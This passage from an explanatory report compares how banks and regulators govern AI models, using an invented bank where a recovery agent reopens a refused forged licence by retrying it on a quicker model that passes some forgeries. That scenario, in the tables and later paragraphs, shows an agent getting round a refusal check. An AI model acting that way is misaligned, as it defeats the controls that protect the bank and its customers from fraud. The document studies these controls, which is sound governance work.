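| Canada, E-23 | Published; takes effect in May 2027 | Techniques that turn inputs into results | Almost certainly | Expectations for all federally regulated institutions |
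| Singapore, AI guidelines | Issued; apply in stages from October 2027 | All forms of AI | Yes, if it is a language model | Expectations for all financial institutions |
| EU, AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | AI systems, according to their use | Yes, but probably not as high-risk | Binding law |

### The forged license under each approach

The table applies each approach to the invented bank, assuming that competent people carry it out.

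| Approach | Who had to foresee the problem | What would have stopped it | Who would find it afterward | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 approach with Sharma's changes | A validator who tests sequences of models | A ban on using the quick model after a refusal | Staff who count passes after refusals | The owner of the configuration |
| IBM's combined program | Developers, challenged by risk staff | A human checkpoint | Risk staff through an alert, or auditors | The business unit |
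| Software | An engineer who writes the requirement | A test that blocks the release | Engineers, if someone complains | The head of engineering |
| Operational risk | A manager who imagines the scenario | Little, the first time; suspending retries after an incident | Fraud investigators, perhaps a year later | The business unit |
| Delegated authority | The manager who grants the agent its powers | A rule that no agent may reopen a refusal | A supervisor who reviews how the agent used its powers | The manager who granted them |

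The delegated authority approach requires the least foresight. A manager doesn't need to know that the quick model passes 40% of forgeries to decide that a refusal should stand until a person reviews it. A validator has to think of testing retries of refused documents on the quick model, and an engineer has to be told that such retries are dangerous. But the manager's rule also stops harmless retries. It may not be worthwhile if most refused documents belong to honest people with shiny licenses, and the manager needs the validators' error rates to judge that.

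Finding such a forgery afterward depends on whether anyone searches for the right pattern. Suppose three get through each day. If auditors recheck a random 200 of the day's 9,700 automated decisions, each forgery has a 2% chance of being in the sample. Over 30 days, the auditors have an 85% chance of drawing at least one of the 90 forgeries, but they still have to recognize it. Searching the logs for documents that passed after a refusal would return all 90 within seconds, along with some from honest customers. None of the approaches guarantees that anyone will run this search, and it works only if the bank saved the refusals.

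The 2011 approach assigns responsibility less clearly than it appears to. The owner of the quick model can say that the selector misused it, the selector's owner can say that the recovery agent ordered the attempt, and the recovery agent's owner can say that the escalation agent should have flagged the case. Somebody has to own the whole configuration. The UK requirement for a responsible senior manager encourages banks to assign such an owner, although that manager answers for the framework and would not normally know about an individual license.

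AI suppliers are unlikely to bear much of the responsibility for the systems they provide. Under Singapore's guidelines, financial institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). US supervisors also hold banks accountable for work they outsource.

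### Where the approaches combine and conflict

A bank can combine most of these approaches if it uses them in the right order. Validators measure how many forgeries get through with and without the retry. A manager uses the result to decide that no agent may reopen a refusal. Engineers code that rule into the dispatcher and test it with every release. When a forgery still gets through, operational risk staff block the account, look for others like it and tell the validators what they missed.

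The first conflict is over speed. Engineers may want to release changes every day, but Han's proposal to renew approval after each material change could delay them for weeks. With the dispatcher, engineers would need new approval only for changes to the permitted routes, models or thresholds. Prompt edits would still need a quick automated test, because a new prompt can change which permitted route the selector chooses.

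Sharma suggests that controls running inside the pipeline may work better than a single validation before launch. But the people who built the pipeline would probably run those controls too, which would make independence harder to maintain. As with tests before launch, validators should choose the test cases, and they could keep some of them secret.

Dividing responsibility among three lines of defense can conflict with naming one accountable person. Developers may assume that validators test sequences, while validators may test one model at a time and auditors may confirm only that both groups followed their procedures. A named person cannot assume that someone else has checked, but is unlikely to understand forgeries, language models and queueing equally well, and so needs the authority to order a test and to stop retries until the results arrive.

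A bank that operates in several countries also faces conflicting definitions. The same recovery agent would be a model in Canada and an AI system in Singapore, while US model risk guidance would not cover it. Using Canada's definition everywhere would be simpler than keeping a separate inventory for each supervisor, because separate lists would soon differ on which version is running. The single list would be longer and would include the fixed retry rule that several of the other definitions leave out.
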